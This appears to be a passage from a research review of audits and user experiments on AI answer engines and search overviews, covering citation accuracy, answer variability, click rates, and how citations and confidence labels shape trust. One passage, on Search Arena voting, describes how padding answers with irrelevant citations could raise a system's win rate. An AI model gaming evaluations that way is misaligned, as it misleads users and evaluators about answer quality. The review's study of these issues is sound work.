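Other audits count an answer as a failure if it omits something it should include, even if it repeats its sources accurately. Hu, Baumann and colleagues, in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, examined 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. According to Agnoli and colleagues' summary, the vast majority of the overviews lacked basic medical safeguards.

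### Which sources the engines choose

In Xu and colleagues' audit, websites cited in AI Overviews had an average credibility score of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the other results on the same page. On average, 29.8% of the domains an overview cited didn't appear on the first page of results. These domains had a slightly higher average credibility score than the cited domains that did appear there.

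Agnoli and colleagues found the opposite for health, although the differences were small. They scored pages on six criteria, such as whether a page showed its author's credentials, references and funding. Pages cited in overviews scored lower than the top five ordinary results on four of the six. The overviews cited more commercial health publishers, such as WebMD, while the ordinary results included more government sites and academic hospitals.

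The audits may disagree because they compared the overviews with different sets of search results. Xu and colleagues used everything on the first page, which averaged about 40 links. Social media and video sites supplied 41% of those links but only 14% of the overviews' citations. Agnoli and colleagues used only the top five results and left out videos.

The overviews probably scored higher mainly because they cited fewer social media posts and videos, rather than because they chose better news sites. Xu and colleagues' own checks fit this explanation. When they counted only websites that a second credibility list also covered, the overviews' advantage shrank to 0.008. When they used a measure based on links between news sites, the difference was not significant.

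The credibility of an overview's sources was almost uncorrelated with the share of its claims that they supported (a correlation of about 0.045). Seo and colleagues likewise found that unsuitable sources and misreported sources were mostly separate problems. Google could therefore cite only highly credible websites and still have roughly as many unsupported claims.

Engines also differ in the kinds of source they cite. In Nguyen and colleagues' audit of mental health questions, ChatGPT cited government sites most often, Perplexity cited academic sites and AI Overviews cited commercial health sites. YouTube alone accounted for 7.7% of the citations in AI Overviews. Citations also varied with the language of the question. ChatGPT gave none in a third of its answers to questions in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana.

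### How many repetitions an audit needs

An answer engine can give a different answer each time it gets the same question. When a query trended again on a later day, Google made the same decision about whether to show an overview in 96% of Xu and colleagues' comparisons. But when an overview appeared both times, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases. On average, 16% of the pages cited on either day were cited on both. Some of this change is reasonable, since trending topics develop from day to day.

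Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, tried to separate variation in the engines themselves from changes on the web. He works at IQRush, a company that measures how often AI answers cite particular websites. He sent the same 200 queries about running gear to Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT every ten minutes for about four hours, too short a time for many web pages to change. A given website's share of citations still rose and fell, most of all on Gemini.

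He also repeated queries on three topics daily for nine days. The websites cited in two answers to the same query typically had an overlap of about 0.3 on Gemini, 0.3 to 0.4 on SearchGPT and 0.5 on Perplexity. At 0.3, two answers that each cite ten websites share four or five of them.

Small differences in websites' citation shares mean little in a single test. In one sample of 200 SearchGPT answers, Tom's Guide received 9.5% of the citations and Runner's World 6.0%. Their 95% confidence intervals overlapped (5.5% to 12.5% and 4.0% to 8.0%), so the order could be due to chance.

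Sielinski estimated a website's share of citations on one topic with an interval five percentage points wide, which took 40 to 50 queries on Gemini, about 100 on Perplexity and at least 150 on SearchGPT. Gemini needs fewer partly because it cites many more sources per answer. Even with that many queries, results from a single day can mislead. National Geographic received 3.2% of Gemini's citations about bird feeders on the first day and almost none afterward.

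Error rates need more answers. Sielinski uses a standard formula as a benchmark for the width of a 95% interval around a proportion p, based on n independent observations:

Width = 3.92 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Measuring an error rate of 11% with a 95% confidence interval five points wide takes about 600 independent answers, and measuring a rate of 45% takes about 1,500. The Tow Center had 200 answers per chatbot, so Perplexity's true error rate, measured at 37%, could plausibly have been anywhere from 30% to 44%, which is still far below Grok 3's 94%.

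Claims from the same overview aren't independent, because one bad source can affect several of them. Even if each of Xu and colleagues' 7,491 overviews counted as only one observation, the confidence interval around their 11.0% would be just 1.4 points wide. Chance therefore matters much less for that figure than the unread videos and social media posts, which could lower it by almost six points, an error that more repetitions would not fix.

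Auditors can measure how reliably an engine answers a particular question only by repeating that question. If an engine gives dangerous advice in one out of ten answers to it, a single test would miss the problem 90% of the time. Five tests, the number that Nguyen and colleagues ran for each condition, would miss it 59% of the time. Auditors would need 29 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the advice at least once.

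### How the companies have responded

Google has repeatedly objected to the choice of questions. In 2024, after strange answers from the new feature spread online, Google admitted in its statement *AI Overviews* that some "odd, inaccurate or unhelpful" overviews had appeared. But it said these were generally for rare queries, such as "How many rocks should I eat?", and that many of the screenshots were fake.

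Google made a similar objection to Oumi's test in 2026. According to Webb, a spokesperson argued that SimpleQA doesn't represent what people search for and that some of its answers are wrong. Google prefers its own corrected version, which has about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini's scores on the two sets differ by only about three percentage points. Webb's reply deals with the complaint about wrong answers, but not the one about unrealistic questions.

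That second complaint matters most when someone applies the error rate to all searches. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, used Oumi's analysis to report that Google gives hundreds of millions of wrong answers a day. That total is sound only if Google answers ordinary searches wrongly as often as it does SimpleQA's deliberately difficult questions.

Xu and colleagues' trending queries are closer to what people type. Almost 30% of the domains cited in the overviews were missing from the first page of search results, which conflicts with Google's claim that the overviews draw on information "backed up by top web results". Google could mean the results of additional searches that users don't see, but outsiders can't check this.

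Only OpenAI and Microsoft responded to the Tow Center, and neither addressed its specific findings. OpenAI wrote that it was working with publishers to improve citations. Microsoft wrote that it respects the instructions websites use to keep automated programs away from their content.

Xu and colleagues ask Google to publish performance targets for each category of search and to give independent researchers direct access to data. For now, auditors depend on software that imitates a human user. Google tries to detect such software, and the tests can stop working whenever Google changes its defenses or page layout.

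## How often users check the sources

Like auditors, users of an answer engine can check a claim by reading the cited page, but surveys are a poor guide to how often they do. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbot answers some but not all of the time, which could mean every second answer or one in two hundred. Another 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. Logs of user behavior provide better evidence.

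### Clicks in everyday searching

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, is based on the web browsing of 900 US adults, who let software record the pages they visited in March 2025. Pew reran their Google searches in April to see which ones produced an AI Overview and which links appeared. About 18% of the 68,879 searches produced an AI Overview.

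People clicked on a source cited in the overview in 1% of their visits to pages with an overview. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They also ended their browsing session more often on pages with an overview (26% against 16%), though a session counted as ended if they left the browser for just five seconds or more.

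Google tends to produce overviews for longer queries and for questions, so people might click less on pages with overviews because of what they asked. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) controlled for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, and the differences in clicking remained. They don't claim that the overviews caused the differences.

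Pew's click rates are probably too low. Pew counted a click only if the next page a person visited matched a link that Google was still showing in April, and it collected no more than three sources per overview. If a link had disappeared by then, the software recorded that the person had left Google for some other site. According to PPC Land, Google also objected to the study, calling its method flawed and its set of queries skewed.

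Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided both problems by recording clicks directly and choosing at random who would see overviews. They had 1,065 people in the US install a Chrome extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension left Google's pages unchanged for one group, while for another it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

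| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, when Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to outside websites per search, when Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The last row tests the method, because the extension had nothing to remove on searches without an overview. The two groups behaved almost alike on those searches. When an overview did appear, it reduced clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% in Agarwal and Sen's June revision of the paper. The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page. PPC Land reports that the effect was clear for informational searches but not for navigational or transactional ones, which were fewer.

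Most of the lost clicks probably came from people looking for an answer rather than checking one, since someone who sees no overview usually has to open a page to get an answer at all. The drop therefore doesn't show that overviews made people check less. Clicks on the citations are a closer measure of checking, and Agarwal and Sen put these at about 8% of all clicks. If that share holds for searches with an overview, people opened a cited source about three times per hundred such searches, which is more than Pew found but still very little.

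The extension sent a third group to AI Mode for every search. They clicked on outside websites 0.36 times per conversation, compared with 0.52 times per search for people using Google as usual. Many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so those who stayed may not be typical.

### References in chatbots

People might check more if their task is to judge the answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions ranged from why leaves change color to whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more against climate change. The instructions didn't mention references. The researchers recorded how often the students clicked on a reference or hovered over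 it, which opens a preview in most of the systems.

Hover and click rates stayed below 25% on all nine systems. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references the researchers had rated as less accurate.

The paper's main text doesn't make clear whether these are shares of references or of answers. ChatGPT averaged 9.5 references per answer, so if the students clicked on 12% of the references, they opened about one per answer, which is a reasonable spot check. If they clicked in 12% of the answers, they checked no sources for most answers. Twelve students are too few to rank nine systems, and many may already have known why leaves change color, which would have given them less reason to check.

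Interviews in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) help to explain the low click rates, though the paper reports no rates of its own. Twenty students were asked to think aloud while using Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser, to look up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and to plan a weekend visit to a city. For most of them, a citation was enough to make the information believable, and they saw no need to open it. One student "would not go the extra step" because the answer already contained the information needed.

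Another student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and trusted one of the citations because of its web address. The student realized that the page advertised "Sage and Thyme", a training program in how to talk to people in distress, only when the interviewer asked what the page was about. The student still thought the answer was right, because excessive bleeding sounded like a plausible drawback, but began to have doubts.

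### When checking is worth the effort

Not opening a citation can be a sensible decision. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who rely too much on AI do so strategically, weighing the benefit of engaging with a task against the effort. On this view, an explanation from the AI won't reduce overreliance unless it makes the answer easier to check. A citation to a forty-page PDF probably won't reduce it either, because the user still has to find the relevant passage.

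For a single claim, the reasoning comes down to one comparison. Checking pays when

p × L > e

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, L is what a mistake would cost the user, and e is the effort of checking. The table works through three invented cases. It assumes that 3% of claims are wrong, which is close to the share that a cited page contradicted in the audit of AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues, and that opening a page and finding the right passage takes two minutes.

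| Claim | Cost of a mistake | Expected loss | Worth two minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year a film came out | 5 minutes | 0.15 minutes | No |
| A museum's opening hours, before a trip across town | 1 hour | 1.8 minutes | Not quite |
| An airline's refund rule, before buying a ticket | 20 hours of work | 36 minutes | Yes |

With these numbers, checking the sources is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than about 67 minutes. For most search engine queries, a mistake would probably waste far less time.

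The risk looks much larger for a whole answer. If 11% of claims are unsupported, as in the same audit, an answer with ten claims has about a 69% chance (1 − 0.89^10) of containing at least one, assuming the claims are independent. In practice unsupported claims cluster, which helps explain why only 58% of the audited overviews contained one, although they averaged about 13 claims. Under the same assumption, if cited pages contradict 2.7% of claims, a ten-claim answer has about a 24% chance of containing at least one contradicted claim.

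Even with a 69% chance of a flaw somewhere in the ten claims, the person with the refund question needs to check only the one about refunds. Checking all ten would take 20 minutes.

The user also has to guess p, which is the harder problem. Users check claims that sound wrong, but most language model errors sound right. Citations can also lower the user's guess even when nobody opens them, as they did for the Copilot users. The comparison also assumes that a check always finds the mistake. If a check catches only half of all mistakes, its benefit halves, and a mistake has to lose the user more than 133 minutes before checking saves time on average.

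### Who checks more, and when

By this reasoning, people should check more when a mistake matters and checking is easy. Two experiments that logged checking under such conditions found much higher rates than Pew did.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer that a language model had written in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. All the participants had a degree and none worked in medicine. The same screen showed the answer, links and a Google search panel. People who saw the answers without any added information clicked on a link for about 56% of the questions and searched the web for 34%.

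Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot, and paid them £0.10 for each correct answer. The chatbot was right on half of the questions. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited. On each question, 62% to 64% of them visited at least one page outside the chatbot.

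| Study | Situation | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Own searches | A click on a source cited in an AI Overview | 1% of visits |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Students judging answers | A click on a ChatGPT reference | About 12% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Hard medical questions, links beside the answer | A click on a link | 56% of questions |
| Yazan and colleagues | Tricky factual questions, payment for correct answers | A visit to any page outside the chatbot | 62% to 64% of questions |

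The rates can't be compared directly, since the last row counts a web search as checking and the first doesn't. The experiments probably also overstate how often people check sources at home. Yazan and colleagues write that most people abandoned the study when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording which pages they visited.

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, checking depended much more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the chatbot more questions, which is a weak way to check an answer it has already given. The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no significant effect on whether people looked elsewhere.

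People were also more likely to visit ordinary websites for questions they thought were too hard for the chatbot. This seems to fit the cost-benefit account, in which people check more when they think an error is more likely. But participants rated difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because the websites they visited disagreed.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment had similar results on trust and habit. When an overview appeared, people who were comfortable with AI tools made 0.14 fewer clicks per search than everyone else.

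Yazan and colleagues designed their study to test the effect of a chatbot's manner. Half of the participants got a neutral chatbot, and the others got the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. The warm version didn't change how often people checked the sources, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong, after adjusting for trust, checking and other differences. The number of correct answers didn't fall significantly, so the effect may be smaller than the doubled odds suggest.

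### Whether checking catches errors

Checking more did not reliably make people more accurate. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, people who saw plain answers were right 82% of the time when the AI was right and 53% when it was wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so 53% is about what guessing would produce, even though they clicked links for more than half of the questions. Nobody answered without AI, so it's unknown how many mistakes the checking prevented.

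Another group in the same study saw each answer split into separate arguments, with an uncertainty score for each. They clicked on links much less, for 32% of the questions, but their overall accuracy was nearly the same (65%, against 66% for plain answers). Either the scores made up for the missing checks or the checks had done little to improve accuracy. This group also targeted its checks better, searching the web for 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, while people who saw plain answers checked about equally often in both cases.

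In Yazan and colleagues' study, the number of ordinary websites people visited was unrelated to their accuracy. One reason is that the researchers chose questions on which web pages conflict. For example, they asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many pages name elephants, based on a better-known 2006 study. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the most common misleading one in the search results, so people who looked it up could easily find a page that agreed with it. The finding applies to questions like these, and a fact that every reliable page states correctly should be easier to check.

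The Copilot students would have had a similar problem. Many said they would check an answer with a search engine, while also believing, correctly, that Copilot had composed the answer from search results. A misleading page that ranks high enough to affect the assistant's answer may also be the first page a person sees when checking it.

People who generally used other AI tools more, such as a second chatbot, were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting them as a way to check answers. The evidence for this is thin, because the same person did no better on the questions where they used other AI tools more than usual. People who think of asking a second chatbot may already be better at finding things out.

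Yazan and colleagues summarize two earlier studies, which also had mixed results. In a medical experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), web searches reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but people with access to the AI still did worse overall than those without it. Aslett and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments on false news and found that searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

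### What a missing click means

Users can check an AI answer without opening its citations, so a low click rate doesn't mean that answers go unchecked. In Yazan and colleagues' study, about two thirds of the participants visited at least one ordinary website, but only 1% of the ordinary pages they opened were ones that the chatbot had linked to. Counting only clicks on citations would have suggested that hardly anybody checked. Some users also already know roughly what the answer should be, and others ask about things too trivial to spend two minutes checking.

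Search researchers used the term "good abandonment" long before answer engines. *Why Don't You Click* (2021) defines it as a search that meets the user's need without a click on a result or a new query. The paper cites earlier research that found it to be common, especially on phones, where people often want a quick fact such as the weather.

*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) shows how much this matters for generated answers. People labeled 6,904 queries as successful or unsuccessful.

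| What the user did | Successful | Unsuccessful | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 4,684 | 325 | 93.5% |
| Didn't click | 1,008 | 887 | 53.2% |

In this sample, a click was therefore good evidence that a search had succeeded, but the lack of one was almost no evidence either way about a particular search. This makes the click rate ambiguous for a company comparing two versions of a search page. Suppose a new feature turns 18 clicks per hundred searches into searches without a click, as overviews did in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. If those 18 searches succeed as often as the searches without a click did here, about seven fewer searches per hundred succeed. If they succeed as often as the searches with a click, the number of successful searches stays the same, even though the click rate falls by the same amount.

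People click a search result to get an answer, but they may click a citation because they doubt the answer they already have. An answer engine that became more persuasive without becoming more accurate could therefore get fewer clicks on its citations.

In Agarwal and Sen's closing survey, people who had seen overviews for two weeks gave Google the same ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it as people who hadn't. The two groups' clicks differed by more than a third, so clicks, ratings or both are a bad measure of how well search served them. The ratings may be the bad measure, since few of these people opened a source that could have shown them a mistake.

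## What makes an answer seem credible

Most people who use an answer engine don't open its sources, so they judge an answer mainly by how it looks and reads. Researchers studied such judgments on ordinary websites before language models wrote answers. The psychologist B. J. Fogg argued that a feature of a website affects its credibility only if visitors notice it and see it as a good or bad sign. A reader of medical advice might notice the hospital's logo but not that the article is ten years old. The communication researchers Miriam Metzger and Andrew Flanagin described mental shortcuts that people use instead of checking closely. People tend to believe sources with familiar names and claims that others endorse or that they have seen in several places. They become suspicious when a page looks unprofessional or seems to be selling something.

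A list of search results gives readers many cues for these shortcuts. Someone searching for the number of planets can see NASA's name, the date on an old encyclopedia page, and two results that give different numbers, eight and nine. An answer engine combines these results into one sentence. Readers can't see the disagreement unless the model mentions it, the source names appear only as small links, and the wording is equally fluent whichever page the fact came from.

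The written answer also has its own cues, such as its length, its citation markers and a notice that AI wrote it. Experimenters can change these one at a time to see which ones people respond to.

### Citations as a sign of quality

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own through a website. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant citations, which were pages that Google returned for the answer, and others got random ones taken from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared only as a number in brackets, and its web address popped up when the participant moved the mouse over it.

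Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations added 0.39 points and that answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with relevant ones.

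They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but in these figures random citations scored only about 0.13 points higher than none, a gap that chance could easily produce with this many ratings. The 0.27 gap is also hard to explain, because a random citation looks exactly like a relevant one until somebody hovers over it, and participants hovered on only about one answer in ten. Most of that gap must therefore come from answers whose citations nobody examined, which suggests that the groups differed in some other way. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, so it probably overstated how certain the differences were.

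People who checked a citation rated the answer lower. Ding and colleagues expected this from the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting somebody means not monitoring them. On this view, people check because they already have doubts. A remark in *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, is consistent with this: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But what people find can also lower their trust. Answers with random citations that somebody had checked averaged 7.55, no better than answers with no citations. The loss of trust seemed limited to those answers, because the same people's trust in later answers did not fall.

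Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment that held the text of the answers constant. They showed 4,927 US adults the answers that Google's AI had given to nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group saw the plain text, and each of the others saw the same text with one change. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The trust score was the average of the five ratings, with the bias rating reversed.

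| Change to the plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share it with a friend | Time spent per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to references | +0.09 | +0.12 | +5.9 seconds |
| Colors marking certain and uncertain passages | −0.16 | −0.18 | −5.1 seconds |
| Share of users who found such answers helpful | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Explanation of how Google's AI answers work | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
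| Presented as an ordinary search result, not written by AI | +0.04 | +0.14 | −2.5 seconds |

References have a real but small effect, less than a tenth of the usual spread between people's ratings. The slight preference for text that people believed AI had not written is less certain. Under a stricter statistical test, the difference in trust disappeared, but the difference in willingness to share remained. The row on other users' opinions averages two opposite versions. Answers that most users had supposedly found helpful scored 0.21 points higher than those that few supposedly had.

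In some answers, Li and Aral replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. This made no detectable difference to trust, even on the first question, where people spent the most time. They conclude that even invalid references create trust. The test was mild, because any other links in the answer still worked and people who clicked no links could not have noticed the change.

Google's answer to a question about government policy to fight inflation was more worrying. It listed measures against deflation, such as increasing government spending, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The title alone should have made a careful reader suspicious, yet inflation was one of only three topics on which adding references significantly raised trust.

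### What happens when users vote

Many developers compare AI systems by asking users to vote. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a website for *Search Arena* where visitors could ask anything, get answers from two anonymous systems with web search, and vote for the better answer. Between March and May 2025, they collected more than 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes from people in 136 countries, covering 13 models.

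They analyzed the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into a ranking. It gives each system a strength s, and the probability that system A beats system B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Miroyan and colleagues started with a formula in which two equally strong systems each win half the time. They added features of the answers, such as length, to estimate how strongly each was associated with winning. People tended to vote for longer answers and those with more citations. On normalized scales, the coefficient was 0.33 for length and 0.21 for the number of citations.

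The researchers then had a language model check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters seemed to value the two almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

These are correlations, and a system that cites more may also write better answers in ways that the model doesn't capture. "Irrelevant" also covers near misses, such as a page on the right subject from which the system inferred slightly too much, and voters might reasonably give some credit for those. But the result agrees with the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, in which engines with less accurate citations were rated more useful.

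If the effect is causal, it could change a ranking. If two systems were identical except that one added enough irrelevant citations to be one unit ahead on the normalized scale, a coefficient of 0.27 would give that system a 57% chance of winning each vote. Two versions of Perplexity's Sonar Pro model, one of which read more search results, had average win rates of 63.9% and 57.6%. Padding an answer with links could therefore raise a system's win rate about as much as a real improvement in search.

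One remedy is to keep the number of citations in the formula, so that the strengths describe how systems would compare if they cited equally often. But this also removes credit for citations that deserve it. Adjusting only for unsupported citations would be fairer, but it would require checking the citations in every conversation, and the cost of checking is one reason the researchers checked only 800. The problem grows if developers train models to predict such votes, which Miroyan and colleagues suggest as a way to evaluate new systems without users, because those models could learn to reward irrelevant links.

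Votes still carry information that outside assessors lack, because only the person who asked knows what they wanted. When three experts judged 100 of the pairs, they agreed with the user on 68%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement probably reflects needs that the experts couldn't see. A vote is therefore good evidence of which answer a user liked, but whether the citations support the answer needs a separate test.

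### Where the sources appear on the screen

Designers can also present the same source in different ways. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, had 394 people talk to a chatbot about a disputed question, such as whether the US should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay. One group saw no sources. Each of the other four saw them in a different place: in a list that opened with a click, in a card that popped up over each citation, at the foot of each reply, or in a sidebar next to the sentences that cited them.

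Sources drew much more attention in the layouts that kept them in view. People moved the mouse over source cards about 27 times with the footer and 24 with the sidebar, compared with about four with the click-to-open list and five with the pop-up cards. They rarely clicked through to a page in any layout, and did so least with the pop-up cards, perhaps because the preview was enough for most people.

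Ratings of credibility, satisfaction and usefulness hardly depended on the layout. Of the 48 coefficients that He and Liu published for such ratings, four were statistically significant, and about two would be expected by chance. The layout had more effect on people's opinions on the topic. Those who used the sidebar moved further toward agreeing with the proposal they had been discussing than those who saw no sources. If this holds up, an interface can make people more persuadable without making them rate it as more credible, and a questionnaire about trust would miss the effect.

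The evidence for persuasion is thin, though. Of the eight effects on agreement that the analysis estimated, only the sidebar's was significant. The analysis also adjusted for how often people hovered and clicked, and because the layout itself had changed those behaviors, its remaining effect is hard to interpret. Since these questions have no correct answer, the experiment can't show whether people moved toward better-founded opinions.

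In a second experiment, *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) asked 372 people to write similar essays and cite at least four sources. They compared the same four layouts but left out the group that saw no sources. The layout again changed what people did, but it did not significantly affect how transparent or trustworthy they found the chatbot. People spent the most time on source pages when the list opened with a click, an average of 69 seconds compared with 23 for the pop-up cards. Card users more often went straight back to writing after inserting a citation, while sidebar users tended to look at more sources.

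He and Liu also had a language model score the essays for critical thinking, including how well they combined sources. Essays scored lower with the sidebar than with the click-to-open list when the chatbot cited few sources, and higher when it cited many. Based on the published coefficients, the two designs would get the same overall score at roughly 18 citations per conversation, and the average conversation had about 26. A sidebar may help people keep track of many sources, but with only a few it may mostly distract them. The scores measure how well an essay is argued, and nobody checked whether its claims were true.

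### Showing uncertainty

An answer engine could also warn people when it might be wrong. Li and Aral tested this with colored passages. Green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or none. Some answers had both colors and others only orange.

They report that highlighting lowers trust whether the confidence shown is high or low. But nobody saw an answer with only green, and most of the drop came from answers with only orange, which scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colors. If these two versions appeared about equally often, the figures imply that people trusted answers with both colors about as much as answers with no highlighting. That would be a more reasonable reaction than distrusting any sign of uncertainty.

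Besides its survey, *When Should I Trust This?* reports an experiment on 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or medication. Half of the answers were wrong. The wrong medical answer, for example, gave a starting dose for a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. Some screenshots indicated high or low confidence with a label, a percentage or a phrase in the answer such as "Plant experts agree". The researchers assigned these signs regardless of whether the answer was correct.

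| What the screenshot contained | Perceived accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Sign of high confidence | 3.77 |
| Sign of low confidence | 3.62 |
| Correct answer | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |

A sign of confidence therefore affected people's beliefs as much as the truth of the answer did. High confidence raised belief in wrong answers about as much as in correct ones. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, this knowledge outweighed everything else, and the type of indicator no longer affected trust. But people do not normally find out whether an answer is correct straight after reading it.

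These results suggest that a confidence label helps people only if it is accurate. If an engine were usually right when it reported high confidence, people who followed the label would believe correct answers a little more. In this experiment, the engine's confidence was unrelated to correctness, so following the label would do no good. The effects were also small, and participants saw screenshots they couldn't click, so a label could not prompt them to check a source.

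People also disagree about what a confidence score means. In interviews for the same paper, some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as how closely it followed its source. One interviewee thought that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Someone who reads confidence this way would be less likely to check a confident answer that is wrong.

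*When Should I Trust This?* describes an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject correct ones more often.

### Measuring appropriate trust

An interface that raises trust is an improvement only if it raises trust in correct answers more than in wrong ones. Trust is appropriate when it rises and falls with correctness. To measure this, researchers need answers they know are right or wrong, and must record how often people accept each kind. Ding and colleagues didn't check whether their answers were correct, and Li and Aral gave every group the same text, so neither experiment can show whether citations made trust more appropriate.

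Suppose two interfaces show people the same yes-or-no answers, half of them wrong. People using interface A accept 70% of both the correct and the wrong answers, while people using interface B accept 90% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Average acceptance is 70% for both, so a survey of overall trust might show no difference, even though only the users of interface B are better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

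Let r be the share of answers that are right, a the share of correct answers that people accept, and w the share of wrong ones that they accept. If somebody who rejects an answer chooses the opposite one, the share of questions they get right is

Accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − w)

| | Half of the answers are right | 90% of the answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Interface A | 50% | 66% |
| Interface B | 70% | 86% |
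| Accepting every answer | 50% | 90% |

When the engine is usually right, people do worse even with interface B than if they accepted every answer. They gain by rejecting half of the few wrong answers, but lose more by rejecting a tenth of the many correct ones. Researchers should therefore report the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, along with the engine's accuracy, instead of a single trust score. The formula also counts every mistake equally, although accepting a wrong drug dose is much worse than doubting a correct one and asking a pharmacist.

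In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, together with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average acceptance | Participants' accuracy |
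|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 72.7% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 51.5% |

People accepted bare answers and answers with sources about equally often, at 73% and 71%. But they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when the answers were bare, and right answers more often when there were sources. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own, which favored the wrong answers. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, so people trusted answers more on average but were not much better at telling which were right.

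The gains were modest, and even with sources people were right only slightly more than half the time. Most participants never opened a link. The researchers found that the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources that public answer engines cite.

When Theta was wrong, adding sources made participants less likely to accept its answer but raised their confidence in their final choice from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Confidence ratings alone would not have shown that sources made participants more skeptical of wrong answers.

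Some of the wrong answers contradicted themselves. Asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations were inconsistent, and Kim and colleagues had not planted the inconsistencies, so the questions may account for part of the difference. Still, an answer engine that flagged its own contradictions would give readers a cue that is actually related to correctness.

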